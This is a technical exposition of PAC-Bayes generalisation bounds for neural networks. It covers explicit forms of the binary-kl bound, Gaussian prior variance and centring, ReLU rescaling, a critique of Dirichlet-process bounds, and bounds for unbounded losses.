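Setting V = 1/4 gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)², which leads to the square-root bound. Since x is at most p, V = p is also valid and gives the quadratic form. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) prove an inequality that amounts to setting V = p(1−q), which is valid because 1−x is also at most 1−q. They call the result the tighter refined Pinsker bound.

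Their second inequality is kl(q‖p) ≥ p − √(2pq − q²) for p ≥ q. Both sides are zero at p = q. As p increases, the left-hand side has slope (1−q)/(1−p) − q/p and the right-hand side has slope 1 − q/√(2pq − q²). The right-hand slope is never larger, because (1−q)/(1−p) is at least 1 and √(2pq − q²) is at most p. Solving for p gives the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had already published the same bound with a different proof.

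The table compares the formulas at K = 0.05, where L̂ stands for L̂(ρ). This value of K corresponds to 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of about 2,991 nats.

| Form | Bound on the test loss | L̂ = 0 | L̂ = 0.02 | L̂ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | L̂ + √(K/2) | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.458 |
| Quadratic | L̂ + K + √(2L̂K + K²) | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.530 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | quadratic, with K(1−L̂) for K | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.484 |
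| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | L̂ + K + √(2L̂K) | 0.050 | 0.115 | 0.523 |
| Exact inversion | kl⁻¹(L̂, K) | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.455 |

The original Tolstikhin–Seldin bound has 2K where the refined one has K, and gives 0.165 in the middle column. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* proves that the exact value is at most 2(L̂ + K), here 0.14, which you can work out in your head as a quick check.

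The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is never above the quadratic form, and it is below Pinsker's whenever

√(2K) + 2√L̂ < 1.

At a training loss of 0.02, this holds for K up to 0.257. At 0.1, it holds for K up to 0.068, and at 0.25 and above it never holds.

The tighter refined Pinsker bound is the best explicit form when K is very small compared with the training loss. K must be below 0.05 at a training loss of 0.1, and below 0.0011 at 0.02. This bound also beats Pinsker's for any training loss above 0.75, though few people would want a certificate for a network with so high a loss. Pinsker's bound is the tightest explicit form over the largest part of the range, as García-Pérez and colleagues show on a map of K against training loss. But a good network with a useful certificate usually has both a low training loss and a low K, where the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is usually the best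 explicit form.

### Fast and slow rates

The formulas differ most near zero training loss because the variance of a Bernoulli variable is furthest from 1/4 there. A network with a true error rate of 5% makes no mistakes on 100 examples with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ = exp(−100·kl(0‖0.05)), or about 0.6%. Replacing kl with Pinsker's 2(p−q)² gives 61%. Using Pinsker's inequality therefore loses most of the strong evidence that an error-free training set provides for a low error rate.

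The form of the bound affects how quickly it improves with more data. At zero training loss, the exact bound is slightly below K. If the KL divergence stays the same, K shrinks roughly as 1/n (a fast rate), so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the bound. Pinsker's margin, √(K/2), shrinks roughly as 1/√n (a slow rate), so halving it takes about four times as many examples.

The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound has a fast term, K, and a slow term, √(2L̂K). The fast term is larger when K is above 2L̂. At a training loss of 0.02 and K = 0.05, the two are about equal. Four times as much data with the same KL divergence would cut the exact margin by a factor of 2.6, from 0.079 to 0.031, but would only halve Pinsker's. With still more data, the slow term dominates and the exact margin shrinks as 1/√n, like Pinsker's, but approaches 28% of Pinsker's size.

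These rates assume a constant KL divergence, but a posterior fitted to more data usually moves further from the prior. Maurer considers it typical for the divergence to grow faster than log n. If it grows in proportion to n, K does not shrink as n increases, so neither rate holds.

### Which form to use

The exact inversion is the better choice for the final certificate because it is never looser than the explicit formulas and takes only a few dozen evaluations of a logarithm. According to Seldin, analysing the binomial distribution directly gives only minor further improvements for error rates.

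For losses that take values between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled cross-entropy, the binary kl bound can be looser than necessary. If the loss is 1/2 on every example, the average has no sampling noise, but the bound is as wide as it would be for fair coin flips. Seldin describes a remedy by Wu and colleagues, the split-kl inequality, which divides the range of the loss into segments and applies the binary kl to each one. This adds a term logarithmic in the number of segments.

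Any of the forms can serve as the training objective. What matters there is the direction of the gradient, which depends on how heavily the objective weights K relative to the training loss. With b for the exact bound and q for the training loss, implicit differentiation gives

∂b/∂K = 1/s and ∂b/∂q = log( b(1−q) / (q(1−b)) ) / s, where s = (1−q)/(1−b) − q/b.

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) gives equivalent formulas. At q = 0.02 and K = 0.05, the correct weight on K is 0.60 times the weight on the training loss. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound makes it 0.68, the quadratic form 1.17 and Pinsker's 1.58. At these values, training on Pinsker's bound gives the KL divergence more than two and a half times the correct weight, which keeps the posterior too close to the prior. The exact gradient is the better default, and *Learning Gaussian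 Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018) reports that optimising the exact bound is stable and works better than optimising looser ones. Pinsker's form is still useful early in training, when K is large, because the exact bound is then almost flat near 1, while, as Dziugaite and Roy point out, Pinsker's still has a usable slope.

A linear form with a fixed λ can also be a good choice, provided that it does not rely on Hoeffding's lemma. For one fixed network and losses between 0 and 1, the average of exp(−λℓ/n) is at most 1 − cL(w), where c = 1 − e^(−λ/n), and this is at most exp(−cL(w)). Multiplying over n independent examples gives E_S exp( ncL(w) − λL̂(w) ) ≤ 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

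L(ρ) ≤ ( λL̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / ( n(1 − e^(−λ/n)) ).

This slightly simplifies another bound by Catoni, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues quote. In the example with a training loss of 0.02, it gives 0.104 for λ = 2n, and at most 0.116 for λ = n or 3n. The Hoeffding version gives 0.178 even at its best λ.

The linear form has a known minimiser, the Gibbs posterior. It also suits stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the training loss from random samples. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) proves that the gradient estimates are unbiased if the bound is linear in the training loss, and argues that their bias is usually small for curved bounds.

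The linear form is also tighter when the KL divergence is only a few nats, because it has no log(2√n) term. In the earlier example with two predictors and 500 training examples, Catoni's bound with Hoeffding's lemma gave 0.062. The binary-kl bound gives 0.015, and the new linear form with λ = 1,000 gives 0.0085.

In the linear bound with log(1/δ), λ must be fixed before seeing the data. Replacing log(1/δ) with log(2√n/δ) allows λ to be chosen afterwards. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that the binary-kl bound then implies the linear bound for every λ simultaneously, so no grid of λ values is needed. At n = 50,000 the replacement adds 6.1 nats. One can then alternate between improving the posterior for the current λ and improving λ for the current posterior.

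A loss with no upper limit also needs a linear form, because the binary kl is defined only for numbers between 0 and 1.

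## Setting the centre and variance of the Gaussian prior

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the prior affects the bound only through KL(ρ‖π), because the exponential moments have the same upper bound for every weight vector. With an unbounded loss, the prior's variance also affects the exponential moment. The task is to choose a centre w₀ and a variance σ², without looking at the data, that give a small KL divergence after training. In a network with a million weights, a variance that is wrong by a factor of two adds about 100,000 nats to the KL divergence, which is too much for a useful bound from 60,000 examples.

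### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

Let the prior have centre w₀ and variance σ² in every direction, and let the posterior have centre m and variance s² in every direction. Write D for the distance ‖m − w₀‖. The log-ratio of the two densities at w is

(d/2) log(σ²/s²) − ‖w − m‖²/(2s²) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

For weights drawn from the posterior, ‖w − m‖² averages ds² and ‖w − w₀‖² averages D² + ds². Substituting these averages gives

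KL(ρ‖π) = D²/(2σ²) + (d/2)( s²/σ² − 1 − log(s²/σ²) ).

The first term penalises moving the centre, as in the case of equal variances. The second term penalises a mismatch between the variances. It is zero when s² = σ² and positive otherwise, and it can grow so large because every weight contributes to it.

| Prior variance σ² | Mismatch per weight (nats) | For a million weights |
|---|---|---|
| equal to s² | 0 | 0 |
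| 1% above s² | 0.000025 | 25 |
| 10% above s² | 0.0022 | 2,200 |
| twice s² | 0.097 | 96,600 |
| ten times s² | 0.70 | 701,000 |
| half of s² | 0.153 | 153,000 |

If each weight i has its own prior variance σᵢ² and posterior variance sᵢ², the KL divergence is a sum over weights:

KL(ρ‖π) = ½ Σᵢ [ ( (mᵢ − w₀ᵢ)² + sᵢ² )/σᵢ² − 1 + log(σᵢ²/sᵢ²) ].

Dziugaite and Roy use this version with one prior variance for all weights. They write λ for that variance, and their s is a vector of variances, not standard deviations. They also state the general formula, for Gaussians whose weights may be correlated. With covariance matrices Σ_π and Σ_ρ, it is

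KL(ρ‖π) = ½ [ tr(Σ_π⁻¹Σ_ρ) − d + (m − w₀)ᵀ Σ_π⁻¹ (m − w₀) + log( det Σ_π / det Σ_ρ ) ].

### Where a Gaussian prior puts its mass

In many dimensions, almost all draws from a Gaussian lie in a thin shell at a distance of about σ√d from its centre w₀. The density is highest at w₀, but there is hardly any volume near it. The squared distance between a draw and w₀ is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean σ², so it stays close to dσ².

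The upper tail has a simple bound. For any t > 0,

P( ‖w − w₀‖ ≥ σ(√d + t) ) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), a paper on a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss, quotes a lemma by Laurent and Massart. By this lemma, ‖w − w₀‖² exceeds σ²(d + 2√(du) + 2u) with probability at most exp(−u). For u = t²/2 with t > 0, the expression in brackets is d + √2·t√d + t², which is less than (√d + t)², so ‖w − w₀‖ exceeds σ(√d + t) with probability at most exp(−t²/2).

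One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks has 471,000 weights, and they start the prior's variance at e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. The standard deviation σ is then 0.050, and a draw's typical distance from the centre, σ√d, is about 34. With t = 5, the probability that a draw lies more than 0.25 beyond that distance is below 4 in a million. The probability that it lies within half that distance of the centre is below exp(−149,000).

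The shell explains the mismatch term. Suppose the posterior has the same centre as the prior but a smaller variance s². Its draws lie at a distance of about s√d, well inside the prior's shell. A standard tail bound for sums of squared Gaussians puts the prior probability of landing that close to the centre at no more than

exp( −(d/2)( s²/σ² − 1 − log(s²/σ²) ) ),

and the exponent is the mismatch term with a minus sign. A prior that is too wide wastes nearly all its mass on weights much further out than any the posterior will use.

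If the prior is too narrow, moving the posterior's centre away from the prior's adds a large amount to the KL divergence. With a million weights and σ = 0.1, a typical draw from the prior is about 100 from its centre, yet moving the posterior's centre by just 10 adds 10²/(2 × 0.01), or 5,000 nats. The typical draw goes far in a random direction, but the prior's standard deviation in any single direction is only σ, so hardly any draws go 10 units, or 100 standard deviations, in the direction that training moved the weights.

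### The best variance for a given posterior

The best σ² balances these two costs. Collecting the terms of the KL divergence that contain σ² gives

(ds² + D²)/(2σ²) + (d/2) log σ².

Its derivative with respect to σ² is zero at exactly one point,

σ² = s² + D²/d,

and this point is the minimum. Putting it back into the formula leaves

KL(ρ‖π) = (d/2) log( 1 + D²/(ds²) ).

The best variance puts the prior's shell at about the same distance from w₀ as the posterior's draws. It satisfies σ²d = s²d + D², where the left side is the squared radius of the shell and the right side is the average squared distance of the posterior's draws from w₀.

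For a network with a million weights, a posterior variance of s² = 0.01 and a distance of D = 10 between the prior and posterior means, the best prior variance σ² is 0.0101. The KL divergence is then 500,000 × log 1.01, or about 4,975 nats. With the same posterior, doubling σ² to 0.0202 raises the KL divergence to about 101,500 nats, and halving σ² raises it to about 158,400. With 60,000 training examples, a training loss of 0.03 and δ = 0.05, doubling σ² from its best value raises the binary-kl bound from 0.15 to 0.85.

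The same example is useful for testing code, because the KL divergence is not symmetric. At σ² = 0.0202, swapping prior and posterior gives about 163,500 nats instead of 101,500. (The appendix of *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* writes the two distributions in the wrong order, but its formula is the correct one for KL(ρ‖π).)

Setting σ² = s² = 0.01 would have given a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, only 25 more than the best variance gives. When D²/d is small compared with s², fixing σ² in advance and giving the posterior the same variance is therefore simple and nearly optimal. Doubling both variances halves the KL divergence to 2,500 nats but raises the training loss.

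*Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a wider prior does not necessarily tighten the bound, even though σ² is in the denominator of D²/(2σ²). Training that aims for a wider region may also end further from the prior's centre.

The formula also implies that the bound is informative only if training moves the weights a limited distance. When d is much larger than n, the smallest possible KL divergence is roughly D²/(2s²). The square-root bound exceeds 1 once the KL divergence reaches 2n, so D must stay below about 2s√n. With s = 0.1 and 60,000 examples, the limit is about 50, whether the network has ten million weights or ten billion. However, larger networks may tolerate less noise per weight, which would require a smaller s and so lower the limit on D.

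### Choosing the variance after training

The best σ² depends on s² and D, which we know only after training, so it needs a grid and a union bound, just as λ did. Dziugaite and Roy, following Langford and Caruana, use

σ² = c·exp(−j/b), for j = 1, 2, 3, …

The constant c is an upper limit on the variance and b sets the spacing. They take c = 0.1 and b = 100, so that neighbouring values differ by about 1%. The value with index j gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, because the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6. In the bound, the price is an extra

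2 log j + log(π²/6)

nats. In the example above, the best variance of 0.0101 is near j = 229, which costs 11.4 nats.

Dziugaite and Roy adjust σ² continuously during training, then round it up or down to a grid value, whichever gives the smaller bound. The mismatch formula, with the best variance in place of s², gives the penalty for rounding. The best variance is at most half a step from a grid value, so this penalty is at most about d/(16b²) nats. With b = 100, that is about 6 nats for a million weights and 6,250 for a billion, so larger networks need a finer grid. Setting b = √d/4 minimises the sum of the grid penalty and the worst rounding penalty. This b is 250 for a million weights and about 7,900 for a billion.

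The grid in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* has b = d. Its proof allows half a nat for rounding the variance, although rounding actually adds far less. Choosing the variance from the grid adds at most 2 log(6n + 3d), about 30 nats for a million weights and 60,000 examples. This is more than necessary, but small next to a KL divergence of several thousand. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses the same best variance and grid spacing.

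A finite grid with equal failure probabilities is simpler. With G values, the charge is log G. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) combines 10 prior variances with 100 settings of the algorithm that produces the prior's centre, and pays log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for choosing among them. (That centre depends on the training data, which requires a separate charge.)

Once the union bound covers the grid, comparing several trained models requires no further correction, because each model is another posterior and the bound already holds for all of them. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) makes this point for models that share the same initialisation and grid.

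### Centring the prior at zero or at the initial weights

Networks start training from random weights w₀, so a prior centred at zero penalises the distance from zero to w₀ as well as any distance that training adds. Zero otherwise seems a natural centre, since nothing in the problem favours positive weights over negative ones.

Dziugaite and Roy's settings show how much centring the prior at zero, rather than at the initial weights w₀, can add to the KL divergence. They draw the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, truncated at two standard deviations, which puts a network of 471,000 weights at a distance of about 24 from zero. With posterior noise of variance e⁻⁶ and the prior variance σ² chosen to minimise the KL divergence, the untrained network already has a divergence of about 95,000 nats from a prior centred at zero. That is so large relative to their 55,000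 training examples that the bound would be useless before training began. With the prior centred at w₀ and σ² chosen the same way, the untrained network's KL divergence is zero.

The prior can be centred on the initial weights w₀ because they are drawn independently of the data. We draw w₀ first, fix it, and apply the bound with that prior. Someone who trains from ten different initialisations and reports the lowest bound has chosen among ten priors, and should add log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence in the bound.

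Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different weight vector that computes the same function. One advantage of centring the prior at zero is that all these copies get equal density. Dziugaite and Roy prove that spreading the posterior evenly over the copies never increases the KL divergence from such a prior, and reduces it by at most the logarithm of the number of copies. For a layer of 600 units, that is log(600!), or about 3,200 nats. They know of no practical way to compute the reduction, and even the full amount would be small compared with 95,000. Random initialisation selects one copy, and if training stays near it, a prior centred there loses little by giving the others lower density.

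Pitas (2019) tested the effect of the prior's centre separately from other choices in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*. Dziugaite and Roy had also fitted the posterior's centre and individual variances, and had merged the ten digits of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, into two classes. Pitas trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units on 50,000 MNIST images. Moving the prior's centre from zero to the initial weights was the main change that made the bounds non-vacuous, even when the prior and posterior shared one variance. Fitting a separate posterior variance for each weight added little or nothing.

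On CIFAR-10, all of Pitas's bounds were vacuous with either centre. Pitas suggests that the networks had overfitted badly. The initial weights are a good centre only when training doesn't need to move the weights far, and a harder task may require a better centre, such as weights trained on a separate part of the data.

### One variance or one per layer

Layers differ in how much noise they tolerate, so a single prior variance cannot match the posterior variance of every layer. The shared σ² that minimises the KL term is the average posterior variance over all weights plus D²/d, where D is the distance between the prior and posterior means and d is the number of weights.

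In a network with two layers of 500,000 weights each and posterior variances of 0.01 and 0.005, the best shared prior variance σ² is 0.0075 if we ignore the distance the weights moved. The variance mismatch then adds about 29,400 nats to the KL divergence. If the posterior variances are 0.01 and 0.0001, the mismatch adds about 810,000 nats, even with the best shared σ² for those values. Giving each layer its own prior variance removes the mismatch in both cases.

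The formulas for a single variance apply to each layer separately. A layer with dₗ weights, posterior variance sₗ² and distance Dₗ has a best prior variance of sₗ² + Dₗ²/dₗ, and it contributes (dₗ/2) log(1 + Dₗ²/(dₗsₗ²)) to the KL divergence. The total KL divergence is never larger than with a shared variance, but each layer needs its own grid, which adds roughly 11 nats per layer with Dziugaite and Roy's spacing. For 50 layers that is about 550 nats, still far less than a twofold difference adds in the example.

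The method stops being useful long before each weight has its own variance. Even a choice between two values adds a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats, per weight, which is 693,000 nats for a million weights. Pitas still derived the best prior variance for each weight, as a sanity check on what a Gaussian prior could achieve, but says the result proves nothing about generalisation. The calculation indicated that better priors exist in principle, but even the idealised bounds remained far from the test-set estimates.

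Individual prior variances add no penalty to the bound if we fix them before seeing the data. For example, we could make each layer's prior variance proportional to the variance of its initial weights and choose the constant of proportionality from a single grid.

*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) trains several parameters of the prior together with the posterior on the same data. This is valid only if the bound holds simultaneously for every prior that training could select, as a union bound over a grid ensures when only a single variance is tuned.

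### Rescaling a network without changing its function

Most hidden units in current image networks apply the ReLU function, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any a > 0 multiplies its output by a, so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and divide its outgoing weights by a without changing the network's function. This rescaling changes the KL divergence, because the Gaussian prior's density depends on the size of each weight.

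Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit and two weights. Let the prior have centre zero and variance 1, and let both weights have posterior mean 1 and variance 1. After rescaling by a, the KL divergence is

a² + 1/a² − 1.

At a = 1 this is 1 nat. At a = 10 it is 99 nats, for a network that makes the same predictions.

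The user can search for the rescaling with the smallest KL divergence without a union bound, because a rescaled posterior is just another posterior. Rescaling does not change the training or test loss, so any reduction in the KL divergence tightens the bound.

For a prior centred at zero, the search is easy. Let I be the sum of the average squared weights (mᵢ² + sᵢ²) over the p incoming weights of a hidden unit, with its bias counted among them, and let O be the same sum over its q outgoing weights. The part of the KL divergence that depends on a is

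( a²I + O/a² )/(2σ²) − (p − q) log a.

If p = q, the minimum is at a = (O/I)^(1/4), which makes the incoming and outgoing sums equal. Otherwise, a² is the positive solution of a quadratic equation. The expression is convex in log a and remains convex when all units are rescaled together. Rouchouse and colleagues use this convexity to prove that updating one unit at a time converges to the single best rescaling.

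The method was tested on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter and the bound to about half, which is consistent with the bound growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

Some of this gain may come from correcting a badly chosen variance. In the MNIST experiments the prior's standard deviation was 1 and the posterior's 0.03, a mismatch of 3.0 nats per weight. When a unit has more incoming than outgoing weights, scaling up the incoming ones brings most of the posterior variances closer to the prior's. Choosing σ² from a grid would also have reduced the mismatch, while adding a few nats to the bound's complexity term. All the priors in these experiments were centred at zero, so we cannot infer from them how much rescaling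 helps when the prior is centred at the initial weights. Any rescaled posterior is still valid with that prior, but the convergence proof does not apply.

Comparing the prior and posterior as distributions over functions could in principle give a tighter bound, because merging weight vectors that compute the same function never increases the KL divergence. Rouchouse and colleagues studied a description of ReLU networks that uses the products of the weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Products of Gaussian weights are not Gaussian, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so they have no usable formula for the resulting KL divergence.

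*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) studies symmetries of the inputs rather than the weights. For example, shifting an image should either shift a network's output correspondingly or leave it unchanged. The paper proves that modifying predictors to respect such a symmetry lowers the KL divergence without raising the expected loss, which is one reason convolutional networks generalise well.

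### Replacing the Gaussian with a Dirichlet process

More radically, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* drops the Gaussian over weights and starts from a prior over data distributions. This prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard way of drawing a random probability distribution. Training a network on a distribution drawn from it gives a random weight vector, which defines a prior over weights. The posterior over weights comes from updating the Dirichlet process with the training examples and training on distributions drawn from the result. For six MNIST networks with between 7,850 and 4.2 million weights, the paper reports error bounds of 8.8% to 16.1%, each 8.7 percentage points above the network's training error.

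The paper compares these figures with bounds from a Gaussian prior, which reach 947% for the largest network. The prior's standard deviation is 1 and the posterior's is 0.048. This mismatch alone adds 2.5 nats per weight to the KL divergence, or about 10.7 million nats in total, which accounts for nearly all of the 947%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Gaussian priors in general.

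The Dirichlet-process bounds are not valid certificates, because the proof needs an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two distributions over weights and doesn't establish one. The paper divides the space of examples into a finite number of cells and computes the divergence from the number of training examples in each cell. Ignoring where the examples lie within their cells can only lower the divergence, so the result is a lower limit on the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. The full divergence between them is infinite when the base distribution is continuous, because the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples and the prior gives them none. This infinite value puts no limit on the divergence between the distributions over weights.

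Random labels expose the mistake. The experiments divide only the images into cells, so the bound's penalty term would stay the same if someone replaced every label with a random digit. The bound would then certify an error rate of about 9% for a large network that memorised those labels, although its error rate on new images would be 90%.

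## Bounding the log-moment generating function of an unbounded loss

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is unbounded because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Squared error in regression is also unbounded. Hoeffding's lemma requires a bounded loss, so the first step of the proof needs another way to bound the exponential moment. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that the assumptions of a bounded loss, independent examples and a data-free prior serve only to bound that moment.

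### Replacing Hoeffding's lemma

Fix a weight vector w, and let ℓ(w,Z) be its loss on a fresh example Z. For t ≥ 0, define

ψ_w(t) = log E exp( t(L(w) − ℓ(w,Z)) ).

This is the log-moment generating function of the amount by which a single loss falls short of its mean. Since λ times the loss gap is a sum of n independent terms, each with exponent λ/n, the moment over the whole training set is

log E_S exp( λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) = nψ_w(λ/n).

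Suppose we know a function ψ with ψ_w(t) ≤ ψ(t) for every w. The average over the prior, Markov's inequality and the change of measure then work as before, with nψ(λ/n) in place of λ²/(8n). Writing t for λ/n, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ,

L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + ψ(t)/t + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / (tn).

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit this bound to Banerjee and Montúfar. Their final formula uses λ where this one uses t, so anyone copying it into code should check for a missing factor of n. With ψ(t) = t²/8, the bound reduces to Catoni's.

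### Why only one tail matters

An upper bound on the test loss must account for the possibility that the training loss is too low because the training set contains too few examples with large losses. A huge loss does not make ψ_w large, because it makes L(w) − ℓ very negative and the exponential close to zero.

A log-normal loss is a good test case because all its moments are finite but E exp(tℓ) is infinite for every t > 0. The usual two-sided theory therefore does not cover it, but ψ_w contains only exp(−tℓ), which is at most 1 for any non-negative loss.

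Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, make the general argument. If the loss is never negative, L(w) − ℓ is at most L(w), so ψ_w(t) ≤ tL(w). The function is therefore finite for every t whenever the test loss is finite. By itself this does not help, because ψ_w(t)/t ≤ L(w) only puts the unknown test loss on both sides of the bound. We need a limit that shrinks faster than t near zero, and the second moment provides one. For every non-negative loss and every t ≥ 0,

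ψ_w(t) ≤ t² E[ℓ(w,Z)²] / 2.

The proof starts from e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. The two sides are equal at x = 0, and the right side minus the left has slope e^(−x) − (1 − x), which is never negative. Put x = tℓ and take the average over Z:

E exp(−tℓ) ≤ 1 − tL(w) + t²E[ℓ²]/2 ≤ exp( −tL(w) + t²E[ℓ²]/2 ),

where the last step uses 1 + u ≤ e^u. Multiplying both ends by exp(tL(w)) and taking logarithms gives the result.

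Zhang and colleagues prove a similar lemma with a larger constant, using the larger of L(w)² and the variance of the loss in place of E[ℓ²]/2. Since E[ℓ²] is the sum of L(w)² and the variance, E[ℓ²]/2 is their average and never exceeds the larger of the two.

Adding a constant to the loss changes its second moment. For example, adding 10 to a nonnegative loss leaves the loss gap unchanged but raises E[ℓ²] by at least 100. If a loss never falls below some number, positive or negative, it helps to subtract that number before computing the second moment.

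The argument gives only an upper bound on the test loss. A lower bound depends on the expectation of exp(t(ℓ − L(w))), and for this Casado and colleagues' method, like any other based on exponential moments, requires the probability of a large loss to decay exponentially.

### The Cramér–Chernoff step

For one fixed w and any t, Markov's inequality puts the probability of a loss gap of x or more at no more than exp( −n(tx − ψ(t)) ). The best t makes this exp(−nψ\*(x)), where

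ψ\*(x) = the maximum over t of ( tx − ψ(t) )

is the convex conjugate of ψ. The result is the Cramér–Chernoff bound. To turn it into a margin, we need the x at which ψ\*(x) equals a given y, here log(1/δ)/n. The condition ψ\*(x) ≥ y holds if some t satisfies tx − ψ(t) ≥ y, which is the same as x ≥ (y + ψ(t))/t. The smallest such x is

ψ\*⁻¹(y) = the minimum over t of ( y + ψ(t) ) / t.

If no t attains the minimum, we use the limiting value. The margin in the PAC-Bayes bound is the same expression, with y = (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/n. With the best λ, the margin is therefore ψ\*⁻¹(y), and PAC-Bayes adds only the KL divergence in y to the classical bound.

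If ψ(t) = vt²/2, the sum y/t + vt/2 is smallest at t = √(2y/v), where it equals √(2vy). For losses between 0 and 1, v is 1/4 and the margin is √(y/2), which gives the square-root form. The same step gives the binary kl when the loss is always 0 or 1. Casado and colleagues note that the exact ψ_w then has the conjugate kl(L(w) − x ‖ L(w)), and they recover the binary-kl bound from it, with a slightly larger logarithmic term than Maurer's.

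The table gives ψ and the margin for the common assumptions. It uses v where the sources use σ², because σ² denotes the prior's variance in this report.

| Assumption, for every w | ψ(t) | Margin ψ\*⁻¹(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in an interval of length R | R²t²/8 | R√(y/2) |
| Sub-Gaussian with variance v | vt²/2 | √(2vy) |
| Sub-gamma with variance v and scale c | vt²/(2(1 − ct)), for t < 1/c | √(2vy) + cy |
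| Non-negative, with E[ℓ²] ≤ M₂ | M₂t²/2 | √(2M₂y) |

Two of the papers contain misprints. In their proof for bounded losses, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the sub-Gaussian variance as R²/2 when it should be R²/4, though their final bound is right. In their sub-gamma corollary, Casado and colleagues put the term containing c under the square root, but their proof has it outside.

A sub-gamma loss behaves like a sub-Gaussian one for small t, but its ψ grows without limit as t approaches 1/c. The extra term cy shrinks as 1/n at a fixed KL divergence, so it matters mainly when y is large. The family suits losses that can fall far below their mean, such as the negative logarithm of a probability density, which has no lower bound. It also gives a second way to handle non-negative losses. Because L(w) − ℓ never exceeds L(w), the standard proof of Bernstein's inequality gives a sub-gamma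 ψ_w with the variance as v and L(w)/3 as c. This uses the variance instead of the raw second moment, but it requires a crude upper bound on L(w).

### Choosing λ after seeing the data

The best t depends on the KL divergence, so using ψ\*⁻¹ after training carries a charge. The one-nat bands of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues work for any ψ in the table. For posteriors with a KL divergence of at most n, the margin is

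ψ\*⁻¹( ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(n/δ) + 1 ) / n ).

With an unbounded loss, a numerical bound may be useful even when the KL divergence exceeds n. A second version of the bound covers this case with infinitely many bands, whose failure probabilities shrink as in Dziugaite and Roy's variance grid. It replaces log n with 2 log(KL + 1) + log(π²/6). A simpler formula has 1.1 × KL + log(10eπ²/δ) in the numerator, but for a neural network the extra 0.1 × KL is far larger than the logarithms it removes.

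Casado and colleagues avoid the union bound altogether. For a fixed w, the Cramér–Chernoff bound implies that nψ_w\*(L(w) − L̂(w)) exceeds any c ≥ 0 with probability at most e^(−c). A variable with that property may have an infinite exponential moment, but shrinking it slightly, from n to n − 1, makes the moment at most n:

E_S exp( (n−1) ψ_w\*(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) ≤ n.

The change of measure and Markov's inequality then limit the posterior average of (n−1)ψ_w\* to KL(ρ‖π) + log(n/δ). By definition, ψ_w\*(x) is at least tx − ψ_w(t) for every t, so this one event yields a bound for all values of t simultaneously:

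L(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + E_ρ[ψ_w(t)]/t + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(n/δ) ) / ( t(n−1) ).

The two methods give nearly the same numerator. With n = 50,000, δ = 0.025 and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, it is 5,015.5 nats with the bands and 5,014.5 with Casado and colleagues' method. It would be 5,003.7 nats if the best λ had been guessed in advance. With infinitely many bands, it is 5,022 nats. That version gives a smaller numerator than Casado and colleagues' method only when the KL divergence is below about 105 nats.

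The assumptions differ much more. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues need a single function ψ that bounds ψ_w for every weight vector w. No such function exists for the cross-entropy of an ordinary network, because multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number increases the losses on misclassified images roughly in proportion, and ψ_w(t) grows too. Averaging the exponential moment over the prior avoids this problem, provided that the prior makes such weights rare enough. Casado and colleagues need only a non-negative loss with a finite average, and their bound contains the average of ψ_w over the posterior. But ψ_w is unknown, so a certificate still requires an assumption about the networks that are likely under the posterior.

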